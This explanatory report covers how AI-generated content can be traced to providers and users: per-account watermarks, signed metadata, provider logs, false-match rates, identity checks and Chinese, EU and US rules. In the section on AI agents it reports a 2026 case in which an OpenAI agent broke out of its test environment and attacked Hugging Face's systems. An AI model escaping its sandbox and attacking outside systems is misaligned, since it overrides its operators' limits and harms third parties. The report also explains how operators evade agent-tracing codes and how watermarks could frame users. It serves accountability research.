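# Tying AI-generated content to verified users and licensed providers: accountability, privacy and competition

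## What generated content can be tied to

Text, images, sound and video made by generative AI need not show who requested them. Some laws and proposals would make this content traceable to the person who requested it and let only officially approved companies offer generative AI systems. Supporters expect such rules to make people accountable for fakes, fraud and propaganda. Critics expect them to reduce privacy and competition, and to push people who misuse AI toward systems that don't verify users.

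### Hosted services and open-weight models

A generative model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the software that computes with them. To train the model, a developer runs software that processes an enormous number of examples, such as sentences, photographs and speech recordings, and gradually adjusts the weights until the model's output resembles the examples. Anyone who holds the weights can then enter an instruction, called a prompt, and get back a new sentence, picture or voice recording. The computation is the same whoever types the prompt, and whether anyone else learns of the prompt depends on whose computer runs the model.

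A hosted service runs the model on the computers of its provider, the company or person that offers the model to others. The provider receives each request along with the account that sent it, so it can log the request, refuse it, or add a watermark to the output, a hidden signal that a matching decoder can read. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, and a user who runs the model at home sends no requests to anyone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes access to models as a scale. Some customers can reach a model only through an app, as with the image generator Midjourney. Others can send requests from their own software, or adapt the model through the provider's interface. At the most open end, users can download the weights, as with Meta's Llama 4.

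A developer that openly releases a model's weights can no longer watch how people use the model, notice patterns of abuse, or trace a given misuse to its source, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese model developer Z.AI. Users can also strip out any labelling mechanism that the developer built into the weights.

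Many people use open-weight models without downloading them. According to *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), they often buy access from a company that hosts the model, and that company sees their requests just as any other provider would. But when another firm builds a product on top of the service, the account belongs to that firm, and the provider doesn't know who the end user is.

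### Five separate links

People who call for AI content to be "traced" may mean any of five things:

1. *AI origin*: a generative model made the content.
2. *Provider attribution*: a particular service or model made it.
3. *User attribution*: a particular account on that service asked for it.
4. *Identity verification*: a particular real person or organisation holds that account.
5. *Provider licence*: the state approved the service.

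The person imitated is often the first to say that content is AI-generated. In December 2026, Los Angeles mayor Karen Bass announced that a circulating clip of her voice was an AI-generated fake, Newsroom America reported. Such a denial rests on the speaker's word, and a politician caught on a genuine recording has a motive to make the same claim. Detection software or marking added by the provider gives firmer evidence. The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark content as AI-generated in a machine-readable form, but *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) points out that naming the provider too would take additional regulation.

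The US Senate's *AI Labeling Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senator Schatz introduced, would take that further step by requiring providers to embed information identifying the system, its version, and the date and time in whatever the system produces. The bill expressly excludes the user's personal information from this requirement, so the embedded information would show only that content is AI-generated and which provider it came from.

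If content has no label, an investigator can look for statistical traces of the model that generated it. Thieu, Zhang and Bai (2026), in *Unknown Aware AI-Generated Content Attribution*, trained a classifier to separate images by OpenAI's DALL·E 3 from all others. It did well on generators covered by its training data and struggled with unfamiliar ones, though adding unlabelled images from the internet improved it substantially. A method like this identifies the model, but not always the service that ran it. If a dozen companies host the same open-weight model, an investigator can't tell from its traces which company, or which person running it at home, generated the content.

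User attribution depends mostly on the provider, which holds the record of which account requested what. *Watermark-based Attribution of AI-Generated Content* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving every account its own watermark. It distinguishes detection, which determines whether a service generated the content, from attribution, which determines which registered user did. The provider can then suspend the user or help the police. But attribution identifies only an account, which may be linked to nothing more than an e-mail address.

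Linking an account to a person requires an identity check, either by the provider or by a third party it relies on, such as a phone company or a state identity service. China requires this check for services that offer "deep synthesis", its legal term for generated or altered media. Under the rules, as translated in Digital Policy Alert's *Regulations on the Management of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services*, providers must check users' real identities, for instance against a mobile or identity card number, and must not let unverified users publish. Even a perfect check establishes only who holds the account. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) notes that a straw man who lends his name is a definite legal person but not the one responsible.

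Attributing content to a provider and tracing it to a user can be separate steps, taken by different parties. In January 2024, shortly before the New Hampshire primary, voters received calls in which a voice like President Joe Biden's urged Democrats not to vote. Working only from the recording, Pindrop, an outside security company, estimated a 99% likelihood that the audio came from the voice generator ElevenLabs, according to PolitiFact. ElevenLabs then traced the clip to its creator and suspended the account, according to an unnamed source quoted in Fortune (2024).

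The names instead became public through reporting by the Associated Press and NBC News, summarised in JURIST's *New Hampshire AI robocall imitating President Joe Biden*. The two outlets identified a Louisiana magician, Paul Carpenter, and the man who had hired him, Steve Kramer, a consultant then working for Biden's rival Dean Phillips. Carpenter said he had thought Kramer was working for Biden. The job took him less than 20 minutes and cost $1. Even a flawless identity check at ElevenLabs would presumably have identified Carpenter but not Kramer.

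A provider licence is tied to the service rather than to an individual clip, so it doesn't show who made a given recording. The state issues the licence, and anyone can confirm it where the state publishes a register. The state can make marking, record-keeping and identity checks conditions of the licence. The United States has been debating a related power. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted the government to be able to stop unsafe models. A blocking power lets the state reject particular models, whereas a licensing system requires every company to get approval first.

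### Traceable, or named in public

A rule can require all these links without making anyone's name public. The legal scholar Daniel Solove, writing on the blog TeachPrivacy, defines anonymity as speaking without publicly linking one's words to one's real name, and traceability as the ability to follow the words back to the speaker. Solove wants both, so that speakers stay unnamed until there is a compelling reason to unmask them. A Chinese regulation on public accounts, published in English by DigiChina as *Internet User Public Account Information Service Management Regulations*, describes a similar arrangement as "real name back stage, voluntary at the front of the stage", meaning that the platform knows who users are but they choose the name the audience sees.

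Michael Froomkin, also a law professor, defines anonymity more strictly in *From Anonymity to Identification* (2015), as the ability to speak without anybody being able to identify the speaker. A verified user whose name only the provider knows is therefore anonymous in Solove's sense but not in Froomkin's. Some of the disagreement over whether identity checks "end anonymity" is about which definition to use.

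Pseudonymity means speaking under a lasting false name, which can gain a reputation and to which readers can reply. *Flood Control on the Information Ocean* (Froomkin, 1996) sorts speakers who hide their identity by whether they use such a name and whether anyone can trace them, which gives four combinations. An unsigned leaflet left on a doorstep at night, without fingerprints, is anonymous and untraceable. Hamilton, Madison and Jay, who signed the Federalist Papers as "Publius", were pseudonymous and traceable, because their publisher knew who they were.

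Froomkin's main example of a traceable pseudonym is anon.penet.fi, a Finnish service of the 1990s that forwarded about 8,000 messages a day. Each message showed a number in place of the sender's address, and the operator, Johan Helsingius, kept the index that matched numbers to addresses. In February 1995 the Church of Scientology, which said that a user had posted a stolen file, got the Finnish police to demand that user's identity. Helsingius disclosed it because he believed the police would otherwise seize the whole database. But if the person who holds the index lives abroad, a judge may be able to do little to identify a user, since judicial assistance between countries is costly and often requires that the act be illegal in both.

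An account on a generative AI service is much like one of those numbers, except that people who hear the finished clip do not see even the number. Who can open the index depends on how the system is designed. He et al. describe a Chinese identity system for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) in which the Ministry of Public Security holds the verified identity and the State Information Center holds the link to the agent. Neither agency can name the owner alone, and the platforms cannot do so at all. Two of the paper's authors work for bodies that run parts of this system, but they openly acknowledge that a state that compels both agencies can name anyone.

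### One faked clip, made three ways

Suppose that ten days before an election, a recording circulates in which a candidate seems to promise a donor that she will close the city hospital. She never said it. Someone gave a voice generator a sample of her speeches and typed the words. *Surge in election-related deepfakes* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the software company Surfshark counted 235 election deepfake incidents in 46 countries, 87 of them in the United States. The count is based on news reports, so it leaves out any fakes the press missed.

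The maker could have produced the clip in any of these ways:

- (a) on a hosted service in the candidate's own country, which holds a state licence and verifies every account;
- (b) on a foreign hosted service that checks nobody and asks only for an e-mail address;
- (c) with an open-weight voice model on a home computer.

| Link | (a) Verified service at home | (b) Unchecked foreign service | (c) Open-weight model at home |
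|---|---|---|---|
| AI origin | Yes, from the provider's marking or logs | Perhaps, from a detector or any marking the service adds | Perhaps, from a detector |
| Provider attribution | Yes | Perhaps, from traces in the audio | No service involved; at most the model |
| User attribution | Yes, from the provider's records | Only if the provider kept records and hands them over | No account exists |
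| Identity verification | Yes, for the account holder | No | No |
| Provider licence | Yes | No | No service to license |

In (a) the police can take the file and a court order to the provider and get a name. In (b) the provider may have something useful, such as a payment record or an internet address, but a court in the candidate's country has little power over it. In (c) nobody has any such record. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), which considers crimes by AI agents whose user nobody can identify, lists proxies, shell companies and open models that need no account among the ways this can happen.

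In all three cases, the social network or phone company that carried the clip may also have records that investigators can use. Those records lead to whoever spread the clip, who may not be the person who generated it.

### The argument in outline

The case for joining identity checks to licences runs like this:

1. If investigators can trace generated content to the person who asked for it, they can punish misuse, and the prospect of punishment deters others.
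2. Tracing reaches a person only where services verify their users.
3. Verification works only where the law confines the market to a closed list of approved providers, because misusers will otherwise pick a service that does not check.
4. The gain in accountability outweighs the cost in privacy, in competition, and in users who leave for unchecked models.

Therefore the state should require identity checks and license providers.

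He and colleagues defend tracing for AI agents whose acts have legal consequences. They argue that monitoring agents, rating their reputations and blocking harmful acts in advance all help, but that monitoring and bad ratings leave an injured party with nobody to sue, and blocking cannot stop every harmful act. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) likewise treats a firm link between an identity and the content it generates as a foundation of accountability. It also notes that the records needed for audits let others build detailed profiles of a person's behaviour across services.

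One can accept part of the argument and reject the rest. The Labeling Act would have providers name their systems without identifying users. Solove accepts tracing, but takes seriously the objections that courts identify anonymous speakers too readily and that stored records get put to new uses.

A narrow version of the closed list would let only approved companies run a service for others, and would not restrict what people run on their home computers. A wide version would let only approved companies train or release a model. This would cover the clip in (c), but only if it were made with a future model, because developers cannot take back weights they have already published.

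## How content is traced to an account

If a hosted service generated the faked clip of the candidate, an investigator still has to trace the audio file to the account that requested it. To prepare for this, a provider can hide a different watermark in each account's output, attach a signed note to each file, or keep a copy of everything it generates to search later.

### A different watermark for each account

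Film studios used this method long before generative AI. They hide a different mark in each copy of a film they send out, so they can trace a leaked copy to whoever received it (Fernandez, 2025, *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI*). Similar marks in cinemas can show which theatre someone filmed the screen in, and even which seat they filmed from.

Jiang and colleagues apply the idea to accounts on an AI service. Their scheme has four steps:

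1. When someone registers, the provider assigns the account a string of 64 bits (zeros and ones) and stores it.
2. Each time the account generates an image, an encoder makes small changes to the picture so that it carries the account's string.
3. When a suspect image turns up, a decoder reads 64 bits out of it. The decoder returns 64 bits from any picture, including a holiday photograph that carries no watermark. In that case the bits are close to random.
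4. The provider compares the 64 bits with every account's string. If the closest string agrees in at least 90% of places, the provider names that account. Otherwise it names nobody.

At least 58 of the 64 bits must match, since 90 percent of 64 is 57.6. Up to six errors are allowed because compressing or blurring a picture makes the decoder misread some bits.

The strings also have to differ enough from one another. When Jiang and colleagues picked strings at random for 100,000 accounts, the two most similar differed in only 8 of 64 bits, so six misread bits could make one person's image look like the other's. They therefore choose each new string to be as unlike the existing ones as possible. Finding the best possible string is NP-hard and far too slow in practice, but their approximate method takes 24 milliseconds per account, and the most similar pair it produced differed in 17 bits. If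 the string decoded from an image differs from one of those two in six or fewer bits, it must differ from the other in at least eleven, so no image can pass the 90% test for two accounts at once.

One experiment simulated 100,000 accounts with 100 images each. The images came from Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and DALL·E 2 and were shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels. When the images were not altered further, the method traced more than 94% of each account's images to the right account, and fewer than 0.1% of accounts had a rate below 98%. It flagged almost none of 1,000 images that AI had not generated.

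Mild compression, blur, noise and changes of brightness had little effect on attribution. Correct attributions fell sharply once JPEG compression went below a quality setting of 40 out of 100, though picture quality had also dropped quickly by then. Anyone who holds the decoder can remove the watermark without visibly harming the picture, so the provider has to keep the decoder to itself or share it only with a trusted body. As a result, the public cannot read the mark directly.

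Pautov, Ivanov and colleagues (2025), in *Spread them Apart*, propose another design in which the account's secret is a list of pixel pairs. A pair encodes a 1 if its first pixel is darker than its second, and a 0 otherwise. The provider adjusts the image during generation until the pairs encode the account's bit string. The advantage is a proof that flipping a bit requires changing pixel brightness by at least half the gap between the two pixels. The drawback is that the provider must read a suspect image once with each account's secret, or three times per account in the version that also withstands rotation and shifting.

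### How often it would name the wrong person

A photograph that no AI generated gives the decoder 64 bits that are, ideally, coin tosses. The chance that they match one particular account's string in at least 58 places is the number of ways to get six or fewer wrong, divided by the number of possible strings:

$$\frac{\binom{64}{0}+\binom{64}{1}+\dots+\binom{64}{6}}{2^{64}} = \frac{83{,}278{,}001}{1.84\times 10^{19}} \approx 4.5\times 10^{-12}$$

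The chance that a photograph matches any particular account is 4.5 in a trillion. The provider compares each photograph with every account, so with 100 million accounts, the chance that it matches at least one is about 0.045%, or one photograph in 2,200.

Real decoders are biased, so Jiang and colleagues also calculate a bound for the case in which each bit matches with probability 0.55 instead of 0.5. The chance of a false match rises to about 6.2 in ten billion per account, and to 6% over 100 million accounts. They call this bound loose. It assumes that the decoder's bias helps every account at once, but a decoder that tends to return a 1 in some position makes a match easier for accounts with a 1 there and harder for the rest. Averaged over accounts with random strings, the chance is again 4.5 in a trillion. The bias does make the risk uneven, and someone whose string happens to resemble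 the decoder's usual output could come up repeatedly in searches for other people's images.

The test on 1,000 images can't show which figure is more accurate, because a sample that small would usually contain no errors if the error rate were 0.045%. The estimate for a large service depends on the formula.

The number of innocent people affected depends on how many items the provider checks. If police forces and platforms send in 10,000 suspect images in a year, and the service generated 100 of them, a search with a false-match rate of 0.045% would identify about four innocent account holders along with nearly all of the 100 right ones. At 6%, it would identify almost 600 innocent account holders, and about six in seven of its matches would be wrong. If a platform checked a million unmarked images, the search would wrongly identify about 450 account holders at the lower rate and 60,000 at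 the higher.

A provider can reduce false matches by demanding more matching bits, but then it misses more damaged images. Here are both effects for 100 million accounts, worked out with the same formula:

| Bits that must match | False match per unmarked image, random bits | False match per unmarked image, bound at 0.55 | Marked images still recognised if the decoder misreads one bit in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
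| 58 of 64 | 0.045% | 6% | 54% |
| 61 of 64 | 0.00002% | 0.006% | 11% |

Comparing the image with fewer accounts avoids that trade-off. If investigators already know that the suspect is one of 10,000 users, the false-match rate falls by a factor of 10,000 without any change to the threshold. So a watermark match is much stronger evidence when it confirms a suspicion than when it comes from a search of the whole customer base.

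### Why text is harder

A picture has thousands of pixels that can be changed slightly without anyone noticing, while a sentence has far fewer places where a different word would work just as well.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains one method now in use. A language model writes one word at a time and chooses at random where several words would fit. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, replaces the ordinary random numbers with numbers computed from a secret key and the preceding few words. The text reads the same, but anyone with the key can check whether the word choices fit it and estimate how likely it is that Claude was involved. The method doesn't work where only one word is right, such as "Mathematica" after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia". Computer code and text that Claude has only lightly proofread carry little of the watermark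 for the same reason.

Short texts are also hard to trace. According to Uuk (2026), in *The Watermarking Era*, the drafters of the EU's code of practice on marking set a threshold of 200 tokens, roughly 150 words, below which they accept that a watermark can hurt the writing. That threshold is for a mark that can only be detected or not, whereas distinguishing 100 million accounts takes at least 27 bits, because 26 bits give only 67 million combinations. In a 200-token passage, that means about one bit for every seven tokens, before any allowance for errors.

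Jiang and colleagues tried their scheme on text anyway, with 64 bits in passages of about 250 words. Correct attributions dropped to nearly zero when software paraphrased the passages, though training the decoder on paraphrased text helped. They also lowered the threshold for text to 0.85, so 55 matching bits were enough to attribute a passage. This lower threshold is harmless with the 100,000 accounts they tested. With 100 million accounts, the formula above gives a false match for about one human-written passage in six, even if the decoder's bits are perfectly random.

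The watermark in Claude's text contains no information about the user, and Anthropic states that nobody can use it to identify a person, organisation or conversation. OpenAI's watermarking focuses on images and audio, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026).

### A signed note in the file

Files such as images and recordings can hold metadata, or descriptive information, alongside the content. A provider can write a note there and sign it cryptographically with a private key that nobody else has. Anyone can then check the signature with suitable software. The leading standard for this is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Camera makers and developers of photo-editing software also use it.

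Signed notes and watermarks have opposite strengths and weaknesses. Anyone can read a signed note, and a forger can't produce a valid signature without the provider's key. But the note survives only as long as people pass on the original file. Jiang and colleagues point out that changing a single pixel invalidates the signature, and Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that taking a screenshot, converting the format or saving the file again can remove the note. People can therefore remove it by accident as well as on purpose.

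The provider decides what the note contains. Anthropic's note records only that Claude made or processed the file. A provider could add an account number, but then anyone who received several files from the same account could read the number and link them. A separate reference number for each file would avoid this, because matching the number to an account requires the provider's records.

### The provider's own log

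The provider can also store its outputs instead of marking them. Song and Shahabi (2025), in *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models*, treat a complete log as the standard for judging every other method. They imagine a ledger of every prompt and response, which the provider can add to but never delete from. With this ledger, there is a definite answer to whether a text came from the provider. Under the strictest rule, it did if its exact words appear in the ledger. A looser rule also counts altered versions, but must specify how much alteration it allows.

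The ledger's rule determines when a watermark detector is wrong. The detector makes a false match when it flags text that the rule wouldn't attribute to the provider, and it misses when it fails to flag text that the rule would. Song and Shahabi think earlier guarantees against false matches were too narrow because they covered only text written independently of the watermark's key. In effect, the guarantees applied only to writers who had never encountered the model's output, which few people can now avoid.

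Song and Shahabi admit that a perfect ledger is unrealistic, and theirs identifies the provider but not the user. If each entry also recorded the account, the same search would find the user who requested the content. ElevenLabs presumably relied on records like these when it traced the Biden robocall to its creator.

Changes to a clip after it leaves the service cannot damage the provider's log, but they can make the clip harder to match to its entry. A recording that has gone through a phone line no longer exactly matches the stored file, so the provider has to search for similar files, and a looser search returns more false matches. Short texts are hard to trace to one account because a service may have written the same ordinary sentence for thousands of people. Once the provider deletes a log entry, it can no longer match content to that entry.

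Only the provider, and anyone who can compel the provider to open the log, can read it. Logging is also the most intrusive of these methods because the log holds everything every user generated, while a watermark requires the provider to store only one string per account.

### Framing another user

Once a watermark can identify a person, someone may want to forge it. An opponent might try to put the watermark of the candidate's press officer on the fake hospital clip to make it seem to come from her own campaign.

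Jiang and colleagues argue that forging another user's watermark is easy for someone with full access to the watermarking system, though few people would have that, and hard for everyone else, because they don't know the string that identifies the victim. They tried a published forgery method, which had worked against several older watermarks, on three newer ones. It failed on all 1,000 images each time. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because they tried only one method of attack and tested only whether a forged image would be detected as watermarked, not whether it would be traced to the victim.

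Framing someone can be much simpler than forging a mark. Suppose the press officer uses the service to generate a harmless campaign picture and posts it. Somebody else downloads the picture, edits it into something vile and posts the result. If the watermark survives the editing, the provider's decoder correctly traces the picture to the press officer's account. Anthropic warns on its help page that people may change content carrying its marks, or mix it with other material, after Claude has processed it.

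A watermark robust enough to survive a faker's attempts to remove it can also survive malicious edits, which makes the problem hard to engineer away. Song and Shahabi note that the restricted forms of unforgeability in earlier work conflict with the robustness a useful watermark needs. They conjecture that cryptographers could build a better scheme, but none exists.

A log of outputs would clear the press officer, because the provider could compare the stored picture with the one in circulation and see what changed. This is a good reason not to treat a watermark match alone as proof, but it is also an argument for keeping more data about everyone. A log would not help if someone had stolen the victim's password, because it would record the thief's requests under the victim's account.

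### Tracing an AI agent to the account that runs it

An AI agent can do harm without leaving a file to examine. It sends messages, fills in forms and probes websites, and the people it affects don't know which company's model it runs on.

In 2026 an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, and OpenAI separately noticed something odd in one of its evaluations. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026), nobody could say where the attack came from until the two investigations were connected. The paper uses the case to show that evidence is split between the victim, who sees only what the agent did, and the model's provider, which sees only which account made which requests.

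One proposed way to trace an AI agent to an account is to plant a made-up reference code in what the agent reads. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, puts the code in a reply to the agent's message or on a page the agent is about to visit. If the agent uses a hosted model, the code usually goes to the provider as part of the agent's next request. The authorised body notes the time and asks providers to search their logs for the code within a narrow time window. The session that contains the code leads to the account.

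In the experiments, codes worked almost perfectly as long as the agent's operator wasn't trying to hide. An operator can destroy them by having software reword everything before the model sees it. For those cases, Chocron and colleagues instead plant patterns of meaning and style, such as an angry caller or a particular way of laying out a page. No single pattern identifies a session, since many callers are angry, so the authority picks a secret combination and the provider looks for sessions that contain enough of it.

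They tested this on simulated chat conversations, web pages and hacking exercises, planting five patterns each time:

| Setting | Patterns that must match | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly flagged | Marked sessions found after general rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 83.1% |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% | 96.2% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 92.9% |

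The false-flag rates apply to each session the provider searches. If 10,000 chat conversations took place in the time window, a 1.5% rate would put 150 innocent ones on the list. A stricter setting, with nine patterns planted and six required, flags 0.2% of innocent conversations, or 20 of the 10,000, but finds only 79% of the marked ones. The provider can identify a single account from the reference code, but the patterns give it a shortlist that a person has to review.

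A determined operator can evade detection, but doing so degrades its messages. When the simulated operator knew the full list of possible patterns and rewrote each one it found, the share of marked conversations that the provider caught fell from 96.4% to 19.2%. With nine patterns planted, the provider still caught 84.7%, and the rewriting lost more than a quarter of the names and numbers in the messages, which a scam agent needs. The results for web pages and hacking exercises may overstate how well the method works, because the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones and gave the detector more information.

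The search happens inside the provider, so the authority sees no unrelated conversations. Chocron and colleagues want requests limited to authorised bodies, each request recorded for auditors, and each match reviewed before anyone acts on it. Their method also works for open-weight models hosted by a company, but not for models the operator runs privately.

### What the law puts in the mark

Fernandez lists China, the European Union and California among the governments that have turned to watermarking to make content traceable. The Chinese and European requirements differ a good deal.

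China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. Providers must state in each generated file's metadata that the content is AI-generated, and include the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. The text, translated in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), encourages watermarks but doesn't require them. Social networks and other platforms must check the metadata and attach a visible notice. According to Inside Privacy, a law blog, the notice describes content as AI-generated if the metadata shows AI origin, possibly AI-generated if only the user has declared it, and suspected AI-generated if the platform has merely found traces of AI generation.

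In an article translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*, Yu Yonghe explained that China chose metadata, even though watermarks are harder to remove, because watermarks would be too complex for many small and medium-sized platforms. Yu heads the technology bureau at the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. For similar reasons of cost, the metadata records only the last platform that distributed a file, although Yu accepted that recording the whole chain would make tracing effective.

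Yu reported that within four months the main services had labelled more than 150 billion items and had given users more than a billion files containing labels. If both figures are right, the great majority of labelled items never left the service as labelled files, and only files contain the hidden record that would help an investigator. Yu also wrote that the system shows who generated the content, but the metadata by itself contains only a company's name and a number.

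China's measures put no user identifier in the file, but they link content to users through the provider's logs. A provider may leave off the visible label at a user's request, after making clear in the service agreement that the duty to label then falls on the user, but it must keep the relevant logs for at least six months. A second translation, of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Notice on Issuing the Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content* (2025), adds that the logs include "information on the provided objects", which seems to mean the people who received the content. The provider must therefore know who received unlabelled content. The measures also forbid anyone to maliciously delete, alter or fabricate labels, or to harm others' rights through improper labelling, which would cover some attempts to frame people.

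Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content, but the mark need not name the provider or the user. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, with a transition period for older systems. The accompanying code of practice is voluntary, though Jones Day, in *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026), expects it to become an important reference point for showing compliance. According to Anthropic, about 190 organisations had signed the code by August. Anthropic says its own way of complying is a watermark that contains no information about users.

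The code also affects who can read the marks. Anthropic offers a free public tool that checks files for its signed notes. Its detector for watermarked text is open only to approved organisations, such as regulators, police forces, fact-checkers, researchers and schools, and to some businesses that need it for their own compliance.

Neither the Chinese measures nor the EU's Article 50 requires a user identifier in the mark, and the US Senate's labelling bill expressly leaves out users' personal information. A scheme like that of Jiang and colleagues goes beyond all three by putting a user identifier in the mark. Under the Chinese measures, an investigator can trace a file to its provider and, if the provider files its records under the file's reference number, to an account. That account should lead to a real person, because China also makes providers check who their users are.

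## Identity checks on people who use AI services

An investigator can use a log or watermark to trace content to an account at most, and whether the account can be linked to a person depends on what the provider checked at sign-up. Proposals for stricter checks usually borrow from banking, where "know your customer" (KYC) rules require banks to identify their customers and monitor how they use their accounts.

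### The steps of a bank's check

A bank's check has five steps:

1. *Collect.* The bank asks for identifying details. In the United States these are a name, a date of birth, an address and an identification number.
2. *Verify.* The bank compares the details with a passport, a credit file or an official register.
3. *Rate the risk.* A pensioner with a savings account gets a low rating. A shell company that moves cash across borders gets a high one, and more questions.
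4. *Monitor.* The bank looks for transactions that don't fit what it knows about the customer.
5. *Report.* The bank sends suspicious cases to a government agency, usually without telling the customer.

A law could apply the same steps to AI services, though they would mean different things for different products:

| Step | Chatbot | Image generator | Developer interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect | Name and date of birth | Name and date of birth | Company's legal name and registration number, and who signs for it |
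| Verify | Photo ID and selfie | Photo ID and selfie | Business records, and the signatory's ID |
| Rate the risk | Higher for accounts that keep asking how to write malware | Higher for accounts that upload photographs of strangers | Higher for companies that resell access |
| Monitor | Scan conversations | Scan prompts, uploads and finished pictures | Scan requests, most of which come from the developer's own customers |
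| Report | Tell police about a credible threat | Report child abuse images | Report a developer whose product serves fraudsters |

Tracing a faked clip to a person requires only the first two steps and a log. The other three steps are meant to catch misuse earlier. They intrude much more on customers of AI services than on bank customers, because a bank monitors amounts, dates and recipients, while an AI provider has to scan people's words and pictures, including questions about an illness or a debt that they may have told nobody else about.

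Identity checks also have a gap when a company builds an app on an AI provider's developer interface, because the provider can verify the company but not the app's users. Banks have the same problem when they handle payments for smaller banks abroad, and they deal with it by asking how the smaller bank checks its customers. An AI provider could ask developers how they check their users.

### How much each proof is worth

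Providers commonly ask for one of four proofs. From weakest to strongest, they are:

- *E-mail address.* Anyone can open a new one in a minute under any name. It shows only that somebody can read the mailbox.
- *Phone number.* A number costs a little money and effort, which slows down people who want hundreds of accounts. It leads to a person only if the phone company checked who bought the SIM card.
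- *Payment card.* The bank that issued the card has normally verified its holder, so police can get a name from the bank even if the AI provider has none. Stolen and prepaid cards defeat this, and people on free plans don't need a card at all.
- *Photo ID with a live selfie.* The document gives a name, and the selfie ties the document to the face in front of the camera. Defeating it takes a good forgery, a convincing fake video, or a willing stand-in.

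How well a phone number identifies a user depends on the country. Chinese phone companies must register SIM cards against identity documents, so a Chinese mobile number works nearly as well as an ID card. Where shops sell prepaid SIM cards without checking ID, a number may not identify anyone.

### China's real-identity rule

This is why China can accept a phone number as proof of identity. The duty to verify users of deep synthesis services, and the ban on offering publishing services to unverified ones, come from Article 9 of the Chinese central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), in force since 10 January 2023. The article names four ways to verify a user:

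- a mobile phone number;
- an identity card number;
- a uniform social credit code, which is the registration number of a company or other organisation;
- the state's public online identity verification service.

The list follows the words "through means such as", so other methods may count. An e-mail address alone presumably wouldn't, since it doesn't establish who a person is.

The rule covers text, speech, images, video and virtual scenes, so it applies to both chatbots and face-swapping apps. It defines users as people and organisations that use such a service to make, copy, publish or transmit information. The provider must therefore verify even someone who generates a picture and never posts it. However, the explicit ban on serving unverified users covers only publishing. On a literal reading of the translation, a provider that lets an unverified visitor try its image generator breaks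 the duty to verify but not the ban.

Article 10 adds something close to the monitoring and reporting steps of a bank's customer checks. Providers must review what users type in and what comes out, keep logs, and report illegal or "negative" information to the authorities. They must also act against the users responsible, with measures ranging from a warning to closing the account. The only step without a counterpart is rating each customer's risk, which would add little because providers must review everyone's requests.

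### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

In the United States, the two largest AI developers have introduced identity checks. OpenAI started with developers who use its models. Singh (2025) reported in Business Standard in April that organisations would need a government-issued ID to unlock some of OpenAI's future models, that one ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, and that not every organisation would qualify.

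OpenAI's current rules, in *API Organization Verification*, are stricter about repeat use. One person can verify only one account or organisation, and someone who tries several times may lose access. OpenAI asks for a business check, an identity check or both, depending on the product. The business check covers the organisation's legal name, address and registration details. The identity check requires an original, physical ID and sometimes a selfie. OpenAI refuses scans, photocopies and official digital ID cards. Developers who fail the check keep their existing access.

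Ordinary ChatGPT users may also have to show ID. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says that the company "occasionally" needs more information for compliance and security, to make sure users are eligible, and that it makes no exceptions.

According to *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, OpenAI also estimates the ages of ChatGPT users, with a model it introduced on 20 January 2026. The model bases its estimate on how long the account has existed, when it is active, how its owner uses it, and the age the owner gave. ChatGPT blocks potentially harmful content for users the model classes as probably minors. They can lift the limits with a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country.

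Anthropic checks the identity of some Claude users through an outside company, Persona. According to *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic asks for a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and possibly a live selfie. Persona holds the images, but Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps them and can look at them when needed, for example to review an appeal.

Anthropic's new privacy policy took effect on 8 July 2026. Its *Updates to our Privacy Policy* says the change applies only to the consumer plans (Free, Pro and Max), not to business plans or the developer platform. According to PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts*, the company may collect an image of the user's ID with its number and date of birth, a photo or video of the face, a template of the face's geometry, and the result of the identity check.

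Anthropic says on its help page that these checks apply to "a few use cases", but the cases it lists are broad. Users may see a request when they open certain features, during "routine platform integrity checks", or as part of other safety and compliance measures.

The company's staff describe a much narrower use of ID checks. In April a spokesperson said the checks applied to a few cases with signs of fraud or abuse, according to Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026). In June another spokesperson, asked about the new policy, pointed to a post by a colleague, Thariq Shihipar. The post said the change was an update to the appeals process and concerned only a "small subset of users" whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, according to TechCrunch's *Anthropic says Claude may want to see your ID* (2026).

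Both descriptions could be true, if the policy sets out what Anthropic may do and its staff describe what it does now. But the policy and the help page matter more to someone deciding whether to open an account, because Anthropic could start checking many more people without changing either.

### Why the companies check

None of these pages gives tracing of generated content as a reason. The companies' reasons concern who may use the service.

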